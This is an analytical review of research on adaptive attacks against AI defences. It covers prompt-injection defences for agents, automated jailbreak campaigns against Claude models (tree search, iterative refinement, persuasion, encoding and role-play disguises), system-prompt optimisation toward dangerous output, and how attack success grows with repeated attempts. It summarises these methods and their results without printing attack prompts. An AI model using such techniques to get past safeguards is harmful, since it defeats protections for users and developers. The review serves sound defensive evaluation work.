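By 2020, nearly all defence developers were running adaptive attacks of some kind, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they chose. Developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or had optimised a score that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. One defence used a separate detector for each image class, and its developers' attack tried to fool all the detectors when only one mattered. Correcting this reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. Some of the 13 breaks were partial,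 like this one, but most of the defences gave no robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that withstanding any existing attack, even an adaptive one, is only a sanity check, because someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop that attack. They also insisted that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. The best automated tool of the time had only partly broken two defences that they broke completely. This advice held only in part in the language model retest five years later. Without human guidance, the same search program broke most of the defences it faced, but it missed nearly a third of the scenarios that people solved.

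Image classifiers still lack a satisfactory defence. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training remains robust in practice, but it scales poorly to larger models, does not generalise to other threat models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

### Two more tests of agent defences

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences a few months before the larger retest. They used 100 cases of injected instructions to do something harmful or steal the user's data. They tested two agents, one running on Vicuna 7B and one on Llama 3.1 8B, though only six of the defences applied to the Llama agent. The attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defence. Every defence failed in more than 50% of cases.

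That figure alone does not show how much the defences contributed. The original injections succeeded only 9% of the time on Llama with no defence, so the adaptive attacks were also much stronger in general. A better comparison is between gradient attacks that ignored the defence and those that took it into account. One defence was a filter for unnatural-looking text, which gradient attacks tend to produce. Attacks that ignored this filter succeeded in 24% of cases on Vicuna and 22% on Llama, while attacks adapted to it succeeded in 76% and 61%. For a defence that paraphrases untrusted text, adaptation raised the success rate from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama.

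Zhan and colleagues also tested the Protect AI detector, which flagged 61% of the original injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. The attacks optimised only the agent's first action. On Vicuna they succeeded on average 90% of the time for single-step harms and 68% for data theft, which takes two steps. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defences. The two models they used are small and have fully exposed parameters, which makes them easier targets than a commercial system.

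*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) appears to measure the difference between static and adaptive attacks directly. It tested seven of the defences from the 2025 retest, along with undefended models, and compared the most successful static attack on each with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3 4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks reached up to 50.0%.

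However, the test cases changed along with the attacks. The static attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on all of them, so He and colleagues used 40, which they chose because a static attack had already broken the undefended model on them. Easier cases raise the success rate even if the attack stays the same. Suppose a third of all cases are vulnerable, and an attack breaks half of those and none of the others. Its success rate would be 17% on the full set and 50% on a subset of vulnerable cases. The subset is also small, so the results are noisy. A rate of 50.0% is 20 cases out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. Picking the highest of six such results pushes the figure up further.

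Averages over all the attacks, rather than the highest for each defence, give a clearer picture. These are for Qwen3 4B.

| Defence | Static attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 vulnerable cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Comparing rows within the last column avoids the problem, because every row uses the same cases and attacks. PIGuard did no better than no defence, so adaptation had removed all of its benefit. MetaSecAlign still prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If anything, the choice of cases favours the defences, because a case was included only if the undefended model had failed on it. However, the adaptive attacks were not especially strong, with an average success rate of only 32.1% against an undefended model on cases already known to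 be vulnerable.

He and colleagues propose a defence, RETA, which trains the model to check each action against the user's task. They blame earlier failures partly on narrow training data, so they train RETA on a wider range of attacks. Each of the six adaptive attacks they tested succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. The strongest succeeded in 3 of 40 cases on Qwen, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. All six are existing methods that revise their text in response to RETA's behaviour. None was designed around RETA's particular weaknesses, so by the standard that Tramèr and colleagues set, RETA has passed only a sanity check.

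Future comparisons could avoid the subset problem by keeping the scenarios fixed. Jain, Hartmann and Li do this in *Adaptive Adversaries* with 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach. The success rate is 0–1% if they count only the attacker's first turn, and they can score later turns with the same scenarios, attackers and defenders.

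### What a broken defence may still be worth

Breaking a defence within 800 attempts refutes the claim that attackers cannot get through, but the defence may still stop cruder attacks or make success slower and less likely. Nasr and colleagues recommend using filters as a limited part of a larger system, because filters are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks. Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of the techniques they broke might improve robustness, but say a strong adaptive test must support any such claim.

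Defenders can reply that real attackers have limited budgets. PIGuard raised the median on Gemini from 13 attempts to 46, which could matter if a failed injection might alert the user or get the attacker's account closed. The true increase was larger, because the median excludes the 29% of scenarios that the search never broke. Spotlighting raised the Gemini median only from 13 attempts to 14, so this argument doesn't support it.

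Athalye and colleagues, like the 2025 group, reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. Their position is persuasive when attackers can run their computations in private, but less so when every attempt goes through a system the defender monitors. Many attackers could avoid most of that monitoring by practising on their own copy of an open model and a public filter. A defence that relies on the effort an attack takes therefore has to keep attackers from obtaining some part of the system, and its developers have to measure that effort, which the 2025 retest did not set out to do.

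The original claims for most of these defences were too broad, and how much of each claim still holds depends on the model. PIGuard and MetaSecAlign reduced some risk under at least one adaptive test. The prompting defences gave Gemini almost no protection.

The retests also left out an important group of defences. Designs such as CaMeL make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so an injected instruction can't add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom helped develop CaMeL, skipped these designs because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. The designs were also left out by He and colleagues, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues had omitted two defences with mathematical guarantees. The long record of broken defences therefore mostly covers defences that try to recognise or resist bad inputs, and provides little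 evidence about those that limit what a bad input can do.

These limits make agents less useful. An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't handle a request to read an email and follow the instructions in it, because the right action depends on the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues note that such designs suit only some tasks, and suggest testing them on scenarios where the agent's actions depend at least partly on what it reads. He and colleagues add that a fair test would need a judge that can distinguish between using information from an untrusted source and obeying instructions in it.

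## Four attack methods on the same 7,826 harmful requests

He et al. tested their adaptive attacks on easier cases than their static attacks, which made it hard to tell how much adaptation had helped. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), mostly avoids this problem by using the same requests for both. The first version, from June 2026, covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A later revision added Fable 5.1 and replaced the judges. The results below are from the revision, except for the June figures included for comparison.

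The requests fall into ten categories of harm, such as privacy, cybersecurity and child safety, and 55 subcategories of 28 to 599 requests each. The attacker had black-box access to the models, and no human expert took part. An attack succeeded if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

### What each method learns from the target

Fixed disguises do not change in response to earlier attempts. AI4I took six from a published collection called h4rm3l and tried each disguise once on every request. Examples include encoding the request and placing it in a stock role-play.

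In one-shot persuasion, an attacking model rewrites each request using a persuasion strategy, such as an appeal to authority. The wording is specific to the request, but the attacking model never receives the target's responses.

In iterative refinement, the attacking model reads the target's last refusal and a score from another model, then writes a new version of the prompt. It does this for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams. Tree search also uses responses and scores, but follows several lines of attack at once. In each of three rounds, the attacking model writes three variants of every surviving prompt, drops any that have drifted off topic, sends the rest, and keeps the four that score highest.

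| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, share of 7,826 requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement, share of requests tried | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion, share of 7,826 requests | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, share of 46,956 attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The top and bottom rows have different denominators, which exaggerates the gap between them. Each request was tried six times in disguise, and each try counts as an attempt. But even if each of the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 was on a different request, the disguises succeeded on only 1.0% of requests. The corresponding maximum for Fable 5 is 0.2%. Tree search therefore succeeded on at least eight times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many for Fable 5. A tester who used only the disguises would have made nearly 47,000 attempts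 per model and found few successful attacks.

### Pooling the four methods

Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded 667 times, iterative refinement 333 times, persuasion 235 times and the disguises 80 times, for a total of 1,315 successes. The four methods made 7,826 + 4,346 + 7,826 + 46,956 = 66,954 attempts, so the pooled attack success rate is 1,315/66,954, or 1.96%.

This figure is low mainly because the disguises account for 70% of the attempts but only 6% of the successes. Without them, the rate would be 6.2%. With one disguise instead of six, succeeding at the same rate, it would be about 4.5%, though the model's safety would be the same in either case.

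Pooling also distorts comparisons between models tested with different methods. Fable 5.1 faced only tree search and persuasion, and its pooled rate is 8.19%. That is about three times Fable 5's rate of 2.72% on the same two methods, but about nine times Fable 5's pooled rate of 0.93% over all four.

The totals also put bounds on how many requests at least one method broke, which is closer to the worst case than any average. For Opus 4.8, adding up the successes of the most successful method in each harm category gives a minimum of 718 broken requests, or 9.2%. The maximum is 1,315, or 16.8%, if every success was on a different request. An attacker with all four methods would therefore have broken between 9.2% and 16.8% of the requests, roughly five to nine times the pooled rate.

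### How much the feedback helped

More than half of tree search's successes against each Fable model came in the first of its three rounds, and few new ones came in the third. In the usual form of tree search, the attacking model writes its first prompts before the target has responded to anything, so learning from refusals, the obvious explanation for tree search's advantage, can't account for those early successes.

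AI4I concludes that further iterations bring diminishing returns. That describes these campaigns fairly, but they ran only three rounds of tree search and 12 of refinement, with modest attacking models. A better attacker might gain more from the later rounds.

Tree search also had many more attempts at each request. With the study's settings, one tree can send 3 prompts in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in the third, or 24 in total. HackAgent's *TAP*, part of the documentation for the toolkit used in the study, lists a default of four parallel trees, or up to 96 queries per request. "One-shot" persuasion may also involve several queries, since HackAgent's *PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts)* lists a default of up to five strategies per request, stopping at the first success.

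An attack can achieve a high success rate just by making many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with response randomness set high. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Earlier researchers had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, using a somewhat different judge. The Italian study's four methods don't include plain repetition, so its results can't be used to separate the value of feedback from the value of trying many times.

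On Fable 5.1, one-shot persuasion succeeded on 7.63% of requests, nearly as many as tree search, and it beat tree search on criminal and economic requests, 15.7% to 11.3%. Persuasion is static, because it doesn't depend on the target's responses. So the six disguises failed for some reason other than being static, although AI4I presents the main result as adaptive attacks beating static ones. A more important difference may be that the other three methods use a language model to write a new, plausible justification for each request.

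On Fable 5, by contrast, persuasion succeeded on only 0.42% of requests and tree search on 5.02%, so either feedback or the additional queries made a large difference.

### Each model failed on different subjects

On cybersecurity requests, tree search and persuasion together succeeded in 1.2% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 9.2% on Opus 4.8, so a study of cybersecurity alone would have made Fable 5.1 look much safer. A study of only criminal and economic requests would have reversed the order, with success rates of 13.5% for Fable 5.1 and 8.2% for Opus 4.8.

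The subcategories differ even more. Some of the smaller differences will be chance, since the smallest subcategory has only 28 requests. Opus 4.8's worst results were on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7% of attempts, and exploit development, at 21.9%. Both Fable models were at or near zero on these. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three overall but the weakest on misinformation, at 21.7%. Testing only cybersecurity requests could not have revealed Fable 5.1's weakness on psychological manipulation, however strong the attack.

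Broad coverage also brings in requests that matter less. About a fifth of the set concerns decisions and cognition, including medical, legal and financial advice and psychological manipulation. An average over all requests gives borderline financial advice the same weight as working ransomware. Chouldechova and colleagues found that similar breadth had weakened another jailbreak test. Complying with only one of its ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy.

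### When the model gives no answer

Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 56.1% for Fable 5. Judges can't rate an empty response as harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will score well.

Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears. The persuasion results change much less, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively, so the models seem to differ in what they say when they answer persuasion attacks.

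Separate safety filters may have produced many of the empty responses. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists both Fable models, but not Opus 4.8, among the models with classifiers that can decline a request. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that flagged prompts sent to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal and no answer. The classifiers looked for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering, which would fit Fable 5's very low rate on cybersecurity.

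If filters caused the empty responses, leaving those responses out ignores a safeguard that worked. An attacker gets no harmful help from an empty response, so the original 5.02% is the better measure of what the attacks achieved against Fable 5. The 9.7% is more relevant to what would happen if an attack got past the filter. It is still a rough guide, because each model answered a different set of prompts, and prompts that pass a strict filter may be milder than those it blocks.

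### How strict the judges were

The June version used three judges and required two votes to count an attack as successful. It reported that tree search succeeded on 11.51% of requests against Opus 4.8. The revision used a new panel to judge the same attacks and responses and reports 8.52%, about a quarter fewer successes. One of the original judges had confirmed 99–100% of the responses it reviewed, so in practice an attack needed only one vote from the other two.

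The new judges also disagree widely. All five evaluated only responses that an automatic scorer had already flagged during the attacks. The strictest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20.0% of them, and the most lenient, GPT-6 Astra Pro, confirmed 66.5%. These percentages are success rates per attempt for tree search and persuasion combined. The number of votes required therefore greatly affects the measured success rate.

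| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but much better if all five judges must agree. So whether Fable 5.1 is the least robust of the three depends on the voting rule.

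More votes do not necessarily make the result more accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels, using 6,642 responses to jailbreak attempts. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

Those judges were older, specialised models, so the frontier models on the Italian panel may well do better. The comparison also used only responses that another automated judge had flagged, which made the task harder by leaving out the easy refusals. The Italian panel has the same difficulty because it also sees only flagged responses. This means it can remove false alarms but can't recover successes that the first scorer missed.

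Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts on tree search and persuasion against a large set of human labels. The researchers read a small sample of persuasion attempts on Fable 5.1 that the judges had unanimously voted successful. About a fifth of the responses began like refusals or warnings and then supplied the harmful content, so a person checking only the opening lines would have wrongly overruled the judges.

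### Changes between campaigns

The attacking model also changed between rounds. A modified Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while a modified Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion attacked Fable 5.1. Some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness could therefore come from a better attacker.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using tree search, iterative refinement, persuasion and a multi-turn attack. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

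The revised study gives three reasons to think the new attacker was not the main cause. The two attackers are similar in size, and both are modified Qwen models. Success rose far more for persuasion than for tree search, whereas a better attacker should help all methods about equally. Tree search's success on child-safety requests also fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, and a better attacker should not lower the success rate.

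The fall on child-safety requests is good evidence that the target changed, at least on that subject. The other two reasons are weaker, because models of similar size can differ in ability, and a more able attacker may not help every method equally. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success was more closely related to an attacker's knowledge of social sciences, such as psychology, than to its scientific and technical knowledge. A newer model might improve especially at persuasion, and a method with few tries has fewer chances to improve on a poor first draft. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

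The iterative refinement results are also incomplete. A software fault stopped the campaign against Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories, and the campaign against Opus 4.8 covered 38. The researchers abandoned refinement on Fable 5.1 because of the cost. The count of 177 successes against Fable 5 is a lower bound, because testing the remaining subcategories could only add to it. The researchers call the 4.70% success rate a lower bound, but those subcategories could raise or lower it.

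AI4I concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. That seems too strong for a particular request chosen in advance, because each method failed on more than 90% of the requests it was used on. The claim is more accurate for an attacker who can choose among subjects, or who has a more capable attacking model than those used here.

### Optimising from standard prompt sets

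An adaptive attack can also use a prompt set as its starting point. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (March 2026), Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues started with 150 prompts from two public benchmarks, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench. They left the harmful questions unchanged and optimised the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They used three optimisers that ordinarily improve a model's performance on a task, and set the task as producing dangerous responses.

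A judge model, GPT-5.1, rated each response from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (actively dangerous). The optimiser used these scores to propose new system prompts. The table gives the average score before optimisation and after optimisation with SIMBA, the most effective optimiser.

| Target | Before | After SIMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.347 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.623 |
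| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.774 |

Qwen 3 8B was the second safest model on the fixed test but the least safe under attack. Anyone using the fixed test to choose between Qwen and Llama would have picked Qwen, even though Llama did better under attack.

Unlike the attacker in the Italian study, this one controls the system prompt, as a developer building on the model can but an ordinary chatbot user usually can't. It also looks for one set of instructions that works well across all the questions, which is the best single column of the grid, whereas tree search attacks each row separately.

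The scores are averages, so they can't be read as attack success rates. A score of 0.347 could mean that about a third of the responses were fully dangerous, or that nearly all were borderline. The starting system prompt already told the model always to answer, so the "before" column is not quite a test of the model in normal use.

The same judge also guided the optimisation and measured the result, so any instructions that exploit its mistakes get higher scores. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 scored responses by hand and agreed with the judge's scores, but 25 is a small sample for four models and three optimisers. They describe no separate test set, so some of the increase may be specific to the 150 questions used in the optimisation. Scoring the final system prompts on new questions, with a different judge, would show how much of the increase carries over.

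## How repeated attempts change a model's failure rate

The AI4I study could not separate the value of feedback from the value of trying many times. Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its new models, include figures that help with this. For several prompt injection tests, they list the attacker's success rate after one attempt and after many.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on the model, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100. These results come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark of Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan took attacks that people had written for a public competition, kept those that worked on several models, and replayed them.

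The 63.0% probably covers the whole benchmark, including jailbreaks and attacks that users type in themselves. Anthropic later corrected some grading errors and reported a failure rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, counting only injections hidden in other material.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance of breaking on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k, which is 38.2% for ten attempts and 99.2% for 100. The reported rate is slightly lower than this at ten attempts and far lower at 100.

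The likely explanation is that some scenarios are harder to break than others. If p_s is the chance that one attempt breaks scenario s, then

ASR@k = the average over all scenarios of 1 − (1 − p_s)^k.

The first few attempts succeed in most of the easy scenarios. Further successes in those scenarios don't raise ASR@k, because it counts each scenario once, and the remaining scenarios are harder than average. The first three rows of this table are invented examples with the same single-attempt rate.

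| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% in every scenario | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| 7.7% in 61% of scenarios, zero in the rest | 4.7% | 33.6% | 61.0% |
| 100% in 4.7% of scenarios, zero in the rest | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, as reported | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |

The curve is highest if all scenarios are equally hard to break, and lowest if a few always break and the rest never do. A single-attempt rate of 4.7% therefore means the rate at 100 attempts could be anywhere from 4.7% to 99.2%, even if attempts are independent. The mixture in the second row comes close to the reported figures, but many other mixtures fit about as well, so the fit doesn't show that 39% of the real scenarios were impossible to break.

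### What counts as an attempt

The formula assumes that each attempt on a scenario has the same chance of success. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the attacker does between attempts.

An attacker can resample, or send the same text again in the hope of a different response. An injection on a public web page is similar, because each agent that visits the page is another attempt. Anthropic notes that one such injection can compromise any agent that processes it. The single-attempt success rate then matters most to the attacker. At a rate of 0.2%, 10,000 visits would produce about 20 successes.

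An attacker can also try a series of different prewritten attacks. If the attacker draws them at random from a pool, p_s is the pool's average success rate on that scenario, and the formula still works fairly well. An attacker who revises the attack after each response can exceed the formula's upper limit, because the chance of success can rise as the attacker learns.

Anthropic's cards include both replayed and revised attacks. None of their tests measures resampling alone, although the model's randomness affects all of them.

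| Test | Model | What changed between attempts | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Different fixed attacks | Up to 100 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection | Opus 5 | Different fixed attacks | Up to 15 |
| Shade, in coding and computer use | Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 5 | Attacks from an adaptive tool | 200 |
| Browser use | Opus 4.5 | Attacks from an adaptive attacker | 100 |
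| Browser use | Opus 4.6 | Ten different generated attacks | 10 |
| Browser use | Opus 5 | Attacks by professional red teamers | 10 |

Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and lessons from human red teamers. For the Opus 5 coding test, Gray Swan tuned Shade on earlier models before using it on Opus 5. This is a weaker test than one with an attacker tuned on Opus 5 itself, and it may favour newer models in comparisons. Anthropic also calls its browser tests adaptive, but the Opus 5 version uses environments that already contain attacks, so the attacker may not have responded to the model at all.

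In the browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and the success rate is the share of individual attempts that worked. For what appears to be the same test, Anthropic gives a rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The 1.4% could be misread as the share of environments broken within 100 attempts. If attempts are independent, that share could be anything up to 76%.

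### Equal rates per attempt, different numbers of broken scenarios

The card for Opus 5 gives success rates per attempt and per scenario for each Shade test, and the results show how much the second rate depends on the spread of successes across scenarios. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% in computer use, but it broke 13 of 40 scenarios in coding and only 1 of 14 in computer use.

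The coding test had 8,000 attempts, so 0.56% is about 45 successes, an average of three or four per broken scenario. The computer-use test had 2,800 attempts and about 15 successes, all in one scenario. If all scenarios had been equally hard to break, about two-thirds would have broken in each test. The figure for computer use is quite uncertain, since one broken scenario in 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about a third. Even so, the two settings would have looked equally safe from the per-attempt rates alone.

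A difference between models on a single attempt can also disappear over many attempts. In a computer-use test that Anthropic reported in February 2026, Shade's single-attempt success rate was 28.0% against Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.6, both with extended thinking. With 200 attempts, Shade broke each model in 78.6% of scenarios.

The same applies to safeguards. Adding them to Opus 4.6 cut the single-attempt rate by almost half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but cut the rate at 200 attempts by only about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. The 200-attempt figures in this test are all multiples of one fourteenth, which fits the 14 scenarios in the later card, so the safeguards apparently protected three of the 11 scenarios that had been broken without them. With Mythos 5 in coding, the safeguards reduced successes per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.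 That rise is probably due to chance, but it is still a reason to look at both rates before concluding that a safeguard helped.

The 17.8% also can't be the success rate of Shade's first attempt on each scenario, because with 14 scenarios that rate would be a multiple of one fourteenth. It must be an average over several attempts, and in the later card Anthropic defines the corresponding rate as the share of all attempts that succeed. If Shade improves as it goes, its first attempt succeeds less often than that average, and the gap between the first attempt and the 200th would be larger than the published figures suggest.

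In browser use, the successes cluster even more. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded (about 48 of 1,290), all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, more than four in ten attempts succeeded on average. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an attacker succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, given ten attempts at each.

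### The same budget with a stronger attacker

In Opus 4.5's first card, Anthropic reported that the Shade attacker broke no computer use scenarios in 200 attempts each when the model used extended thinking. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of the attacker, which broke 78.6% of scenarios with the same number of attempts. Without extended thinking, the rate rose from 28.6% with the original attacker to 85.7% with the new one.

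The result of 0% at 200 attempts therefore depended on the original attacker as much as on the model. That attacker would also have made Opus 4.6 look very safe, since it succeeded in no scenarios with extended thinking and in 7.14% of scenarios (apparently one in 14) without it.

This is a reason for caution about the best result in the Opus 4.6 card. Shade never broke that model in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards. But the Opus 5 card reports that Shade broke Opus 4.8, a later model, in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with extended thinking and 38 of 40 without. Either the attacker had improved or Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6. Running the newer attacker on Opus 4.6 would show which, but Anthropic doesn't report that comparison.

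Anthropic notes that this setup deliberately favors the attacker, and Damianakis and Psounis say the same of their own tests. Many real attackers could not fail 200 times unnoticed, but a weak attacker's 200 attempts are still not a good substitute for a strong attacker's ten.

### How much revision adds

To measure the value of revision, a tester has to keep everything else the same, including the number of attempts. The benchmark that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 does this in part. The attacker has up to 15 rounds to revise its approach. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker can't succeed by gradually weakening its refusals over a conversation.

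Jain and colleagues report that the success rate rises from 0–1% in the first round to 8.3–19.0% over all 15 rounds. The scenarios stay the same, so this is a much cleaner comparison than the one by He and colleagues.

However, the attacker also gets 15 tries instead of one. At a 1% success rate, 15 independent first rounds would break up to 14.0% of scenarios without any learning. The top of the reported range is higher, which suggests that revision helped, but the first-round rate is too uncertain to confirm this. The 945 published transcripts cover three attackers, three defenders and 21 scenarios, which works out to five runs of each combination, or 315 per defender. A 1% rate is then about three successes, and the true rate could be nearly 3%, which is high enough that repetition alone could explain the whole increase.

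An attacker that expects 15 rounds may use the first to explore, so its first attempt could be weaker than if it had only one. Comparing 15 independent first attempts with 15 rounds of revision would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of learning between rounds.

The benchmark's scenarios also differ in difficulty. Opus 4.6 failed in 8.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent overall. But in one scenario Opus 4.6 failed 60% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each failed 7%. With 15 runs per scenario, 60% is nine failures, or roughly a third of Opus 4.6's total across all 21 scenarios. The models' rankings also varied a lot between scenarios.

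Together, the three attacking models produced up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone. Some apparent resistance to 15 rounds is therefore due to the limits of the particular attacker, and more rounds with the same attacker might not overcome them.

### Extrapolating to larger budgets

Developers can rarely test with as many attempts as real attackers will make in total, so it would be useful to predict the failure rate at 10,000 attempts from the rate at 100. The Opus 4.5 figures show why this is hard.

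Two models can fit the failure rates at one attempt (4.7%) and ten attempts (33.6%) but predict different rates at 100. The earlier mixture of breakable and unbreakable scenarios predicts 61%, while a beta distribution, a standard curve for chances that vary smoothly between 0 and 1, predicts about 85%. The reported rate was 63.0%, so the cruder mixture model was much closer in this case, but we couldn't have known to prefer it from the first two rates alone.

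A third point isn't enough to tell the two invented mixtures below apart. In both, 60% of scenarios have a 7.77% chance of breaking on each attempt. In mixture A, another 9% of all scenarios have a 0.4% chance per attempt, and the other 31% never break. In mixture B, the remaining 40% all have a 0.078% chance per attempt, or about one in 1,300.

| Attempts | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
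| 10 | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 100% |

Both match all three reported figures, but one levels off and the other ends with every scenario broken. The outcome depends on scenarios that almost never break within 100 attempts, so a test of that size provides very little information about them.

On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which replays fixed attacks from a later competition, Anthropic reports that Opus 5's failure rate without additional safeguards rises from 0.2% at one attempt to 2.0% at 15. The table compares these rates with those of two other models and with the rate expected at 15 attempts if every scenario were equally difficult.

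| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts with equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Opus 5's few failures could be spread evenly across the benchmark's 28 scenarios or concentrated in one, and its average failure rates of 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% at 15 attempts are roughly consistent with either. An even spread would give about 3.0% at 15 attempts, which is fairly close to 2.0%. But the averages would also be 0.2% and 2.0% if one scenario broke on 5.4% of attempts and the other 27 never broke. In that case the rate could never exceed 3.6%, which is one scenario in 28, however many attacks the tester replayed. If all 28 were equally difficult, a 2.0% rate at 15 attempts would grow to about 24% at 200.

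That range helps in comparing the benchmark with Shade's adaptive attacks, which broke 32.5% of Opus 5's coding scenarios in 200 attempts. Much of the gap between 2.0% and 32.5% could come from the larger number of attempts alone, and the scenarios also differ. The two results are compatible, but they don't measure how much adaptation helps an attacker.

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported, so the Opus 5 figures probably describe the newer model fairly or slightly overstate its failure rate. Comparing them with the 63.0% for Opus 4.5 is not a good way to measure progress, because that figure comes from a benchmark Anthropic has since retired, and the new one uses different scenarios and stops at 15 attempts. The 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 can be compared directly because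 both models faced the same attacks.

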